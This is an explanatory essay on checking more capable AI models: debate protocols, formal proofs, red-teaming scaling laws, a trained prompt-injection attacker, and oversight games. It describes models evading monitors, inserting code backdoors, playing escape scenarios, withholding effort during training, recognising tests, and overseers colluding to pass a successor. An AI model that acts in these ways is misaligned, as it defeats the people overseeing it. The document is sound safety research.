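Writing out a complete argument may be impractical, so debaters would like to divide it as they go. Alice splits her claim into subclaims, Bob picks one he thinks is false, and they repeat this until a human can judge what is left. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano described a serious problem with this method in *Debate update*.

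Suppose N is the product of two large primes and Alice claims that N is prime. Bob can quickly disprove this with a standard test, but the test doesn't reveal the factors. Alice argues for her claim by dividing the possible factors into ten ranges and saying that none contains a factor of N. Both debaters know that this argument has a flaw, but neither can find it. To choose the right range, Bob has to know roughly where the smaller factor lies. If he guesses, he is right one time in ten, and he has to be right again every time Alice divides the range further, which takes about 300 rounds for a 2,048-bit N.

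Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by making Alice write out everything. In prover–estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, introduced, she can still divide her claims, but Bob no longer has to find the flaw:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. Alice receives a small reward if a random draw with Bob's probability matches her answer.
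2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, which together imply a new probability for the current claim. If it has moved in the direction Alice named, she gains the difference. If it has moved the other way, she loses it.
4. Alice picks a subclaim, which becomes the current claim. The stakes are now ρ times higher, where ρ is a number set in advance.
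5. After d rounds, a human judges the remaining claim, and Alice gains or loses the difference between that verdict and Bob's last probability.

Bob's score is the negative of Alice's. In the factoring example, he can give each claim of "no factor here" a probability of 90%. If Alice picks a range and says that 90% is too low, nine times in ten she is right and gains the error of 0.1. One time in ten the range contains a factor, and she loses the error of 0.9. Her average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. To do better, she would have to know something about where the factor is.

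This is outcome indistinguishability with Alice as the distinguisher. Bob doesn't need the true answers, only probabilities that Alice can't tell from the truth. The theorem has two parts:

- Completeness: if Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is stable, she can score at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever Bob does.
- Soundness: for every Alice, there is a Bob who holds her average score to at most Pr[her answer is correct]/ρ^(d+1) + η. For questions of n bits, he needs a circuit of about q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η² gates, each of which may call Alice.

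The designer can make the margin η as small as they like. An argument is stable with factor ρ if the main claim is wrong with probability at most ρδ whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most δ. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug support it, the claim that most do is stable with ρ = 4. A proof in which all q steps must hold has ρ = q.

Bob's circuit is polynomial in size but still large. A majority vote among three subclaims has ρ = 2, so after ten levels an honest Alice may score only 1/2048. If η is 5% of that, Bob needs about 3 × 10¹⁷ gates for a 1,000-bit question, ignoring a constant factor. Nobody can run the procedure that constructs him, because it uses the true answers at every step, so developers would have to hope that training finds a good enough Bob some other way.

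The theorem itself needed repair. The 2025 version defined stability incorrectly, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected the error in a revision of July 2026.

### Objections to debate, and newer protocols

Soundness doesn't require stability, so a dishonest Alice gains nothing from an unstable argument. But an honest Alice with only an unstable argument loses too. In the discussion of *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Beth Barnes objected that the protocol therefore doesn't solve the original examples of obfuscation. The protocol rules out any argument in which errors accumulate.

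Irving agreed that the practical problem remained and called for more experiments with people. Jacob Pfau replied that obfuscation now threatens only completeness, which he considered significant progress. Barnes answered that completeness had always been the problem, since a judge can stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She seems right, though the protocol accepts stable arguments that such a judge might reject. Brown-Cohen and Irving show that stable arguments exist when there is enough independent evidence. It is an open question whether a human judge can tell that evidence is independent.

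A commenter called Gurkenglas asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving answered that the theory assumes two similar models, and that the guarantee fails if Alice is stronger. Although the judge can be weak, Bob can't be much weaker than Alice.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) describes a protocol that removes much of this difficulty. Alice marks every subclaim true or false. Bob can have her argument thrown out if it is too sensitive to errors. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities he calculates from the argument's structure.

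Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support a claim, and that a majority is enough. If the majority doesn't support it, at least 17 of the 66 must be wrong, so if Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has more than a one in four chance of finding an error. If she says that only 50 papers support it, a single error would overturn the result, and Bob would have only a one in 50 chance of finding it. He can reject that argument for being too sensitive to a single error.

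If Alice's answer is wrong, she loses each debate with probability at least 1/ρ^d, whatever she does. For ρ = 4 and d = 3 levels, that probability is at least 1/64, so there is at least a 99% chance that she will lose at least one of 293 debates. Checking everything would mean judging 99³, or about 970,000, bottom-level claims. Bob never has to know which subclaims are false, so Alice gains nothing from being far more capable than he is.

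Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that gets only verdicts from people can do much better. Any checker limited to m questions has an advantage of at most m/ρ^d in telling some true claim from a false one.

A second debater isn't always necessary. Chen and colleagues object that debate requires equally able models, at least one of them truthful. They construct protocols with a single prover for computations whose result stays the same when a small fraction of the human judgements are wrong. If that fraction is 5%, the protocol that needs the fewest judgements uses on the order of 20, but it is an argument, which means it is sound only against efficient provers. Their proofs, which are sound against unlimited provers, need more judgements when some depend on earlier ones. They also cite a theorem that no such protocol can work for every computation, because if a single wrong judgement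 could change the result, the verifier would have to check everything.

All these protocols rely on the human to answer the final question correctly. If raters err independently 10% of the time, a majority of three errs 2.8% of the time. But if the same misleading phrase fools all three, adding raters doesn't help, and a dishonest Alice can put such phrases in her subclaims. UK AISI lists this kind of systematic error among the open problems for debate.

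A model can also engage in exploration hacking, withholding its best answers so that training never reinforces them. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) therefore requires separate evidence that the model isn't passing up substantial reward.

An early attempt to train models with prover–estimator debate failed. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained two copies of Llama-3.2-1B to debate questions about long passages, with larger models as judges. The debaters exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into uninformative strategies, and debate didn't make them more truthful. Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the game's equilibrium and what training can reach. Llama-3.2-1B is very small, so this is weak evidence about larger models, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find the equilibrium, whatever the model's size.

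### A proof of 17 million lines

Mathematicians already use weak checkers to certify the work of far stronger provers. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, is about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a comparatively simple program called a kernel checks every step. No person could read it all carefully, but Lean users had certified it by the next day.

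The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four conditions: the formal statement is right, the code compiles, the code proves that statement, and the proof is valid. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports a separate check. All 175,187 files compiled, and the theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms. A second, independently written kernel accepted all 1,484,729 declarations the theorems depend on. Rubinstein could confirm the theorem while his explanation for human readers was still incomplete.

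This kind of check doesn't need randomness or a second prover. If Lean's rules are consistent and its kernel implements them correctly, the kernel rejects every attempted proof of a false theorem, no matter who wrote it.

A bug in the kernel would break that guarantee, and a strong prover might be good at finding one. The Lean and Mathlib communities therefore used several checkers, written in different programming languages. Two come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. The checkers also ran on an export containing only the raw proof, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

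No proof checker can verify that a formal statement means what people think it means. For example, the Riemann hypothesis is about the zeros of the zeta function, which is often defined as an infinite sum. That sum converges only in a region where the function is never zero, so a version of the hypothesis stated only for that region would be trivially true. Lean would accept a short proof of it, but the proof would show nothing about primes.

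Here the statement was reliable because people had settled it beforehand. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) published it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year before the proof, and experts in Lean and number theory examined it carefully. Two independent tools then confirmed that the 17 million lines proved exactly that statement.

### Stating a safety claim

Some safety claims are precise enough to check with interactive proofs. For example, a developer might want to prove that an AI agent's computer can connect only to approved addresses. Model checkers are programs that prove a system never reaches a forbidden state, and *iSMC* (2026) describes one that certifies its results with interactive proofs. Such a proof holds however capable the agent is, provided that the real hardware and software match their formal description.

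Claims about a model's own behaviour can be formal too. An example is "No prompt of up to 1,000 bits makes this network output this string." The problem of deciding such claims is in PSPACE, so by Shamir's theorem, if the claim is true, a prover could convince an efficient verifier that has the network's weights. The proof would rule out even a single bad prompt that no red team would ever find.

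The prover might have to consider 2¹⁰⁰⁰ prompts. Researchers have proved claims about the performance of small networks by using their internals, but according to *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024), that approach doesn't yet scale to larger models and harder problems.

"This model never helps anyone build a weapon" is much harder to state formally, because whether an answer helps depends on what the reader already knows, what materials they have and what other people have told them. A developer could replace it with the formal claim "this classifier never rates the model's answers as harmful", but a proof of that claim would not rule out harmful answers that the classifier fails to recognise.

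Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that when a claim has both formal and informal parts, debaters could prove the mathematical subclaims in Lean and debate the rest. The two methods complement each other well because one wrong step can ruin most mathematical proofs, while empirical claims can often rest on many independent pieces of evidence.

Even a reliable way to get true answers might not make a model safe. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael rejects the argument that truthfulness would solve alignment by letting people ask the model what the right thing to do is.

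### Models that prove their answers

A developer can also require a proof with each answer instead of trying to prove something about the whole model. Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum call models trained to provide such proofs "self-proving".

Suppose a model says that the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159 is 53. The verifier checks that 53 divides both numbers. The model also points out that 212 − 159 = 53. Any common divisor must divide this difference, so none can be larger than 53. The verifier can be certain of the answer after a few lines of arithmetic, even if half of the model's other answers were wrong.

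As Chen and colleagues explain, soundness holds for self-proving models in the standard sense, so the verifier rejects a wrong answer with high probability whatever the model does. Completeness holds only on average over a distribution of questions, so the model may fail to prove some correct answers. The soundness guarantee is better than a high test score, which doesn't show whether a given new answer is right. But a proof covers only the answer it comes with, and a model that proves one answer may still misbehave on the next task.

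The method also needs a verifier for each kind of question. *Neural Interactive Proofs* notes that self-proving models rely on verifiers that people write by hand. A verifier that checks common divisors is easy to write, but nobody knows how to write one that checks whether medical advice is good.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) considers a verifier who is a person and may make mistakes while checking. It distinguishes a limit on the verifier's error rate that holds for every strategy the model might use from an average error rate over a set of tasks. Suppose a reviewer misses 5% of ordinary errors but 60% of errors involving conditional probabilities. She would appear reliable on a test of ordinary errors, but a model that confined its false claims to conditional probabilities would get 60% of them past her.

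## How red-teaming and oversight succeed or fail across a capability gap

An interactive proof protects a weak verifier because a theorem limits how often any prover can fool it. Nobody has such a theorem for a red team or for a monitor that watches a model at work, so only experiments can show how well either does against a more capable model. Researchers set up many pairs of tester and model, measure the capability gap in each pair, and record how often the tester succeeds.

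### Red teams made of models

Researchers can't easily vary how capable a human red team is, but they can have models of different ability attack one another. Panfilov and colleagues did this in *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025), using more than 500 attacker-target pairs covering 29 targets. The attackers used four automated methods that imitate human red-teamers. They made 25 attempts at each of the first 50 harmful requests in HarmBench, a public collection. An attacker counted as succeeding on a request if its best attempt got a harmful answer.

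More capable attackers succeeded more often. An attacker's average success rate rose roughly linearly with its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning. Success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker.

Panfilov and colleagues summarised this with a formula based on logits. The logit of a share p is ln(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. It is 0 at 50%, about 2.2 at 90% and about −2.2 at 10%. The median fit is

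logit(success rate) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

where the gap is the logit of the attacker's MMLU-Pro score minus the logit of the target's.

The estimate for human red-teamers uses an assumed score of 0.898, which has a logit of 2.18. A target that scores 0.95 has a logit of 2.94, so the gap is −0.77. The formula gives 1.73 × (−0.77) − 0.79 = −2.12, which corresponds to a success rate of about 11%.

| Target's MMLU-Pro score | Gap for a human at 0.898 | Predicted success rate |
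|---|---|---|
| 0.898 | 0 | 31% |
| 0.95 | −0.77 | 11% |
| 0.98 | −1.72 | 2% |

Even against an equally capable target, the attacker fails on more than two-thirds of the requests. To succeed on half of them against a target that scores 80% on the test, it would need to score about 86%. Each time the target's odds of answering a test question correctly double, the attacker's odds of success fall by about 70%.

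These rates apply only to 25 attempts. If all requests are equally hard and attempts are independent, a success rate of 2.3% with 25 attempts would become 21% with 250 and 60% with 1,000. But if attacks always succeed on one request in 50 and never on the others, the rate will stay at 2% however many attempts the attacker makes. The formula doesn't distinguish these cases, although the first target is much more dangerous to release to millions of users.

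### Weak points in the fit

Some targets, such as Meta's early Llama models, are far from the median, which suggests that a target's resistance depends on its training as well as its general ability. The fit is also weak for closed reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before answering and whose weights are not public. It explains only 29% to 47% of the variation in attackers' success against them. The formula is therefore least reliable for the models developers would most like to use it on, because closed reasoning models are the ones in the study most like those that leading companies release now.

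Small errors in the benchmark, such as a few wrong answer keys, could also double or halve the predicted success rate near the top of the scale. If the target in the last row of the table scored 0.97 instead of 0.98, the prediction would be 4.6% instead of 2.3%.

The human score is an assumption, and the attackers in these experiments were all models. A test of academic knowledge is a questionable measure of how well a person attacks a model or how well a model resists. Panfilov and colleagues found that attack success was associated with high scores on the social science parts of MMLU-Pro, so skill at persuasion may matter more than skill at physics. Human red-teamers also share discoveries, use software and learn from earlier exercises, which a test score doesn't measure.

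There is a more basic difficulty with predicting how humans will do against future models. The formula gives the attacker's ability and the target's ability equal weight. A more general version would be

logit(success rate) = a × attacker's ability − b × target's ability + c

and the gap alone is enough only if a = b. By running many attackers against one target, researchers can measure a, because the target stays the same. They can't measure b this way. For that, they have to compare different targets, which also differ in how their developers trained them to refuse.

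The forecast for humans keeps the attacker fixed and makes the target more capable, so it depends entirely on b. The experiments are good evidence that a weak attacker misses failures a stronger one would find, but weaker evidence that a model becomes harder to attack because it is more capable.

### A sturdier model or a weaker tester

Suppose a red team gets harmful answers to 30% of its requests from one model and 5% from its successor. Fewer attacks may work on the new model, or just as many may work but be too hard for this team to find.

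A stronger attacker can help separate these explanations. If it succeeds 30% of the time against the new model, the first team missed a lot. If it also succeeds only 5% of the time, the model is robust against both attackers, though perhaps not against an even stronger one. Panfilov and colleagues' data allow this comparison for any target weaker than some of the attackers, but a developer about to release its most capable model may have no stronger attacker to test it with.

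It could instead train a model specifically to attack. The attackers in the study by Panfilov and colleagues didn't learn from one target to the next, and later experiments show how much difference learning can make.

### Attackers that learn

In reinforcement learning, a model tries many approaches and training strengthens those that earn a reward. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) trained the small model Qwen3-8B this way, rewarding it for successful attacks. The best version's average success rate rose from 34% to 85% on the kinds of goal it had trained on, but only from 21% to 29% on new kinds.

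According to the median fit, an attacker that scored 50% on MMLU-Pro would have to reach about 80% to gain as much as Qwen3-8B did on familiar goals, but only about 57% to match its gain on new goals. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different targets and requests. But it shows that an attacker's general ability can be a poor guide to its strength, and that a trained attacker may be strong in one area and ordinary in another.

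*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a far larger attacker that OpenAI trained. The model, also called GPT-Red, specialises in prompt injection, which means planting text where an AI agent will read it, such as on a web page, to make the agent follow the attacker's instructions. It started as a copy of GPT-5.5, and its training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for a recent production model.

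Wallace and colleagues compared attackers on scenarios from a 2025 competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human competitors when it had to write a single attack without testing it. It did better when it could test attacks on the target first, and GPT-Red did better still. GPT-5.5 and GPT-Red probably have similar general ability, so a formula based on general ability would predict similar success rates. Wallace and colleagues caution that humans may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red doesn't consider.

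OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In the competition scenarios, GPT-Red's success rate fell with each newer model from GPT-5.3 onwards, to below 4% against GPT-5.6. The attacker was the same throughout and regularly beat the earlier models, so a weak tester does not explain the decline well. GPT-5.6 seems more resistant to attack, at least by GPT-Red.

It is less clear whether GPT-5.6 resists other attackers equally well, because it had trained on attacks from GPT-Red, the model that was testing it. Wallace and colleagues partly checked this by training GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and testing it on the stronger half. They also held out whole datasets and all of agentic coding from training. On these tests, the model resisted between 50% and 89% of attacks on average, though scoring errors account for some of the failures. Its failure rate can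 therefore be below 4% or well above 10%, depending on how the testers choose the attacks.

After the researchers corrected one grading error, the results showed that GPT-5.6 had also resisted every attack that human competitors wrote in 2025. This test is weaker than it may sound, because the competitors wrote those attacks for older models and had no chance to adapt them to GPT-5.6.

OpenAI trains attackers and defenders together, so that each learns from the other. In a smaller experiment of this kind, the attacker's success rate dipped whenever the defender learned to resist its current approach, then recovered when the attacker found a new one. Someone who measured the success rate during a dip would have thought the defender much safer than it was, because the attacker had not yet adapted.

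### Stronger but narrower

A trained attacker may succeed more often because it repeats what works. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter attacker and a smaller defender in turn, and measured how varied the attacker's attempts at the same harmful behaviour were before and after training, across 26 behaviours. In three runs, the ratio of variety after training to variety beforehand fell to 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63, while the attacker's success rate continued to improve.

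A follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), looked for the cause. Successful attacks were more alike than attacks in general, and new attempts resembling earlier successes worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than those resembling earlier failures. An attacker rewarded only for success therefore drifts towards its past successes. After twelve rounds, the ratio had fallen to 0.496 against a defender that never changed, compared with 0.891 against one that also learned. Updating the defender delayed the narrowing but didn't prevent it.

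A weaker attacker that tries many styles of attack can be more useful to an auditor than a stronger one that tries few. Suppose a model's only weakness is to a style that an untrained attacker uses in 5% of its attempts and a trained attacker uses in 0.1%. In 100 attempts, the untrained attacker will almost certainly try that style at least once. The trained attacker has only about a 10% chance of trying it, even if it succeeds much more often against other models.

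Wallace and colleagues saw similar narrowing when they trained attackers against a single defender. They found that training against many defenders with different weaknesses encouraged an attacker to look for each one's weakness. In one test with nine defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on another, which suggests that the attacker had learned several approaches. They describe GPT-Red's attacks as highly diverse, but they base that judgment on reading the attacks. Tava's measurements show why a developer should measure the variety of an attacker's attacks as well as their success, but they come from much smaller models and don't show that GPT-Red has the same problem.

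### The effort behind a failure

A success rate also doesn't show how much work went into the attacks. For human red teams, a natural measure of effort is expert hours before the first failure. If experts need two hours to break one model and forty to break its successor, a one-day exercise will probably find a fault in the first and none in the second, although both have one. Reporting the hours would show that the second model was harder to break without implying that nobody could break it.

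We also can't tell from the hours spent on red-teaming whether a model is robust or its testers are weak. Forty hours of work by people who have never attacked this kind of system may be worth less than two hours by someone who has. A developer could measure a team's skill by recording how long the team takes to find known faults in an older model, though a new model may have different kinds of faults.

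For automated attackers, the corresponding measure is the number of tokens, or small units of text, that they process. Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 the same ten tasks, in which the attacker had to make a coding agent leak data, and plotted successes against tokens. Over three runs each, the two attackers made similar progress on the easier tasks. GPT-5.5 then stalled, while GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks on the harder ones. The two would have looked equally strong in a test with a low token limit.

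An attacker's success also depends on how it uses its queries. Wallace and colleagues gave one model a fixed number of queries to a target. The attacker succeeded more often when it could refine its attack after each answer than when it made the same number of separate attempts, and this advantage grew with the number of queries. A red team that reports how many attempts it made should therefore also report whether it used the target's earlier answers to refine later attempts.

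### Four games of oversight

Besides red-teaming, a weaker tester may have to monitor a model's work, question it or decide between competing arguments. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) compares several of these tasks by treating each as a game between two players. The Guard tries to keep control, and Houdini tries to escape the Guard's oversight.

They scored the players with Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the Guard has rating G and Houdini has rating H, then

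Pr[the Guard wins] = 1/(1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Equal ratings give the Guard a 50% chance. A deficit of 400 points gives it a chance of 1/11, or 9.1%.

Each model received two ratings in each game, one for playing the Guard and one for playing Houdini. A model may be better at catching deception than at practising it, or the reverse. Engels and colleagues measured general ability with a separate Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

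They expected skill at a game to depend on general ability in three stages. Below some level g₁, a player is hopeless and a little more ability makes no difference, as with a toddler at chess. Between g₁ and a higher level g₂, skill rises in a straight line. Above g₂ the player has mastered the game, and more ability is no use, as with two perfect players of noughts and crosses, who always draw. In symbols, a model with general rating g has skill

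- E₁, if g is at most g₁
- E₁ + α(g − g₁), if g is between g₁ and g₂
- E₂, if g is at least g₂

where α is the number of points of skill gained for each point of general ability.

Engels and colleagues first tested this on a simple counting game with a known winning strategy. Models wrote programs to play it, and the programs' ratings roughly followed the three stages, with some deviations among the weaker models. For the oversight games, they used a statistical criterion to decide whether the data justified including the flat stages.

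The four games were these:

- In Mafia, five villagers play the Guard and one secret Mafia member plays Houdini. The Mafia member eliminates a villager each night, and everyone discusses and votes on whom to eliminate each day.
- In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question over three rounds, and a judge who can't see the source material picks a winner. The judge is the Guard and the debaters play Houdini.
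- In Backdoor Code, Houdini alters a program so that it still passes its normal tests but gives a wrong answer on one input that Houdini has chosen. The Guard inspects the code and decides whether it contains a backdoor.
- In Wargames, Houdini plays an AI that is trying to escape from a fictional company, and the Guard plays its monitor. A third model narrates five simulated months and decides whether the AI got out.

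Engels and colleagues used the fitted lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed against a model 400 points more capable than the first Guard. In these estimates, the Guard can use intermediate overseers when they improve its chances.

| Game | Guard's skill as ability rises | Houdini's skill as ability rises | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Rises faster than Houdini's | Rises | 13.5% |
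| Debate | Rises | Flat | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Rises slowly | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Rises | Mostly flat | 9.4% |

### Why the games differ

Debate's estimated success rate of 51.7% is by far the highest of the four, but it is only 1.7 points better than a judge would do by tossing a coin. In the other games, a player who acts at random almost never wins, so their lower figures may reflect more actual oversight. The debaters' skill was flat partly because they argue against each other, so a more persuasive debater faces a more persuasive opponent. The theory of debate relies on this benefit, but in this experiment it mostly helped capable judges.

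A weak monitor can lose almost every time, even to an opponent that gains nothing from being more capable. In Wargames, more capable models were hardly better at escaping, but if the 9.4% estimate of the Guard's success rate came from a single game, the Guard would have been 394 points behind in skill at that game.

Backdoor Code has the opposite pattern. Among the models tested, Guards had the advantage, and even the strongest Houdinis did little better than 50% against the weakest Guards. But Houdini's skill rose so steeply with capability that the fitted lines predict a large advantage for Houdinis more capable than those tested.

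The line rose steeply because more capable models were better at writing backdoors that worked, meaning that the altered program passed its tests and failed on the chosen input. Working backdoors from more capable models were no more likely to get past the Guard. The line might therefore flatten if every model could already write working backdoors. It might steepen again if models learned to hide them better.

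All four estimates go beyond the data. The 14 models in the study had Chatbot Arena ratings from 1103 to 1377, a range of 274 points, so no pair was 400 points apart. Engels and colleagues ran the experiments in early 2025, and the strongest model they tested was a version of GPT-4o. The estimates depend on the lines staying straight far above that level.

The games are also simple, as the authors acknowledge. They prompted the models to behave deceptively instead of training them to, and pretending to escape in a story is very different from escaping. The Narrator's idea of a plausible story may have affected who won. The Narrator put the same invented scientist, Dr Anya Sharma, into 12% of the Wargames transcripts.

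The different slopes are a further reason to doubt that the capability gap alone can predict a tester's success. A point of general ability did not help both sides equally in any of the four games. If that is also true of red-teaming, two pairs with the same gap could have very different success rates, depending on how capable the models in each pair are.

### A chain of overseers

One proposal for overseeing a much stronger model is to do it in steps, which Engels and colleagues call nested scalable oversight. A trusted weak model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of an even stronger model, and so on. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

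Suppose first that the Guard and Houdini have equal skill whenever they have equal general ability, and that each point of ability adds one point of skill. A Guard facing a 400-point gap in one step wins with probability 1/(1 + 10) = 9.1%. One intermediate overseer splits this into two 200-point gaps. The Guard wins each step with probability 1/(1 + √10) = 24%, so it wins both with probability 5.8%. With four steps of 100 points, it wins all four with probability 1.7%.

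Adding steps always lowers the chance of success in this case. With two steps, the chance is 1/(1 + √10)². The denominator expands to 1 + 2√10 + 10, which is larger than the one-step denominator of 1 + 10. With more steps, the denominator still contains the 1 and the 10, plus other positive terms. Intuitively, a Guard who is even slightly less capable than Houdini still loses more than half the time, so the smaller gap at each step never makes up for having to win more games.

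Intermediate overseers help if the Guard's role is easier. The table uses the same formula, but gives the Guard a lead in skill when both players have equal general ability.

| Guard's lead at equal ability | Total gap | One step | Two steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 9.1% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| 400 | 400 | 50% | 58% | 52% |
| 800 | 800 | 50% | 83% | 88% |

In the last row, the players are evenly matched when there is a single step. With four steps, the Guard is 600 points ahead at each step and wins 97% of the games, so it wins at all four 88% of the time. A developer should therefore try to make the overseer's task easier before adding overseers. In Backdoor Code, for instance, the developer could give the Guard the original program to compare with the altered one.

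Engels and colleagues found that the best number of steps rose with the capability gap in Mafia, Debate and Wargames, where the Guard gains more from general ability than Houdini does. In Backdoor Code, two steps were best for some moderate gaps, but a single step was best for large ones, because Houdini's skill rises faster than the Guard's. Even with the best number of steps, oversight generally succeeded less often as the target became more capable.

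Oversight usually has to work more than once. Suppose each attempt to oversee a new model succeeds 95% of the time, far better than any of the four estimates, and a single failure means losing control for good. The chance of still having control then falls below half after 14 attempts.

The product also assumes that the steps are independent, which is doubtful in practice. The overseers may all miss the same weakness, especially if the same company trained them on similar data. And if the first overseer wrongly approves a model that would try to escape, that model then judges the next one and may let it through on purpose.

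## What a failed attack shows about the model

A developer about to release a model can't usually run hundreds of controlled matches between testers and models. It has one red team, one new model and perhaps a report that the team found nothing. To conclude from this report that the model is safe, it needs several more premises:

1. The team looked for every kind of harm that matters.
2. It recognised harmful behaviour when it saw it.
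3. If the model had a serious flaw, the team would probably have found it.
4. The model behaves in real use as it did in the tests.
5. Later attackers will be no more capable or persistent than the team.

Most of these premises are less likely to hold when the red team is weaker than the model. A weaker team may not think of everything the model could do, may miss subtle flaws in its answers, and may run tests that the model recognises as tests. The third premise is the easiest to quantify.

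### The weight of a clean result

Suppose a model either has a serious flaw or doesn't. By Bayes' rule, a clean result changes the odds as follows:

odds of no flaw afterwards = odds of no flaw beforehand × Pr[clean result if there is no flaw] / Pr[clean result if there is a flaw]

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. If the team never raises a false alarm, the top of the fraction is 1. If the team also finds an existing flaw 90% of the time, the bottom is 0.1 and the ratio is 10. The table starts from even odds.

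| Chance the team finds an existing flaw | Likelihood ratio | Confidence that there is no flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 53% |
| 50% | 2 | 67% |
| 90% | 10 | 91% |
| 99% | 100 | 99% |

The starting odds matter just as much. If nine in ten models of this kind have a serious flaw, a clean result from the team that finds such flaws 90% of the time raises confidence that the model has none only from 10% to 53%.

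A team's clean reports can also become weaker evidence when the model changes but the team doesn't. Suppose the team had a 90% chance of finding a flaw in last year's model if it had one, but has only a 50% chance with this year's. The likelihood ratio for a clean report has then fallen from 10 to 2, even if the two reports look identical.

How much confidence a developer needs depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) uses this to derive the required ratio. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, a developer who starts from even odds needs a ratio of 100. Only the team in the bottom row of the table reaches it.

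False alarms also weaken the evidence from a failed attack. Kaur imagines a red-teaming campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails, the likelihood ratio in favor of the model being acceptable is 0.9/0.1 = 9. If the campaign would also succeed against 85% of acceptable models, the ratio is only 0.15/0.1 = 1.5. If it succeeds equally often against both, its failure is no evidence either way. A single attack success rate therefore doesn't show how strong the evidence from a failed attack is.

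### The rule of three

We often want to know how frequently a model misbehaves, rather than whether it ever does. If it fails on a share p of inputs, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So after n trials without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that p is at most about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

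If 1,000 trials produce no harmful answers, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of harmful answers is about 0.3%. At that rate, a model that answers a million similar requests a day would give about 3,000 harmful answers a day.

The limit applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car tested in very little snow. If the car completes 10,000 test trips without an accident, the rule limits its accident rate to 0.03% on trips like those. The rule gives no limit for someone who drives through snow on nearly every trip. It also gives none for a deliberate attacker, who picks the worst input instead of a typical one.

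Kaur compared two popular benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real requests to chatbots. By two measures of similarity, the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as much as they resembled the real requests. Most of the real requests were ordinary, though, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

The trials also have to be independent. Benchmark authors often write many prompts from the same template, and a model that refuses one will probably refuse the others. Suppose 520 prompts come in families of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 between results in the same family. Under the standard correction, which Kaur treats as a rough guide, they are equivalent to about 520/(1 + 24 × 0.1) = 153 independent prompts. The limit on the failure rate then rises from about 0.6% to about 2%.

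Results on different prompts depend on each other much more strongly if the model recognises the test. Suppose a dangerous model has a 10% chance of recognising a benchmark and behaving well throughout. It then has at least a 10% chance of a clean result however long the benchmark is, so the likelihood ratio can never exceed 10. After the first few thousand prompts, a million more would add almost no evidence.

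### A ceiling for benchmarks

Kaur defines the evidential ceiling of a test as the largest factor by which a single result can change the odds, given a fixed budget. For benchmarks, Kaur compares a model that misbehaves on a share p of prompts with one that does so half as often. After n clean prompts, the odds of the safer model rise by a factor of

((1 − p/2) / (1 − p))ⁿ

The table shows what this means for a benchmark of 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench.

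| Harm rate p | Chance of a clean result despite this rate | Factor from 520 clean prompts | Prompts needed for a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 13.7 | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 1.3 | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 1.03 | 46,049 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 1.003 | 460,514 |

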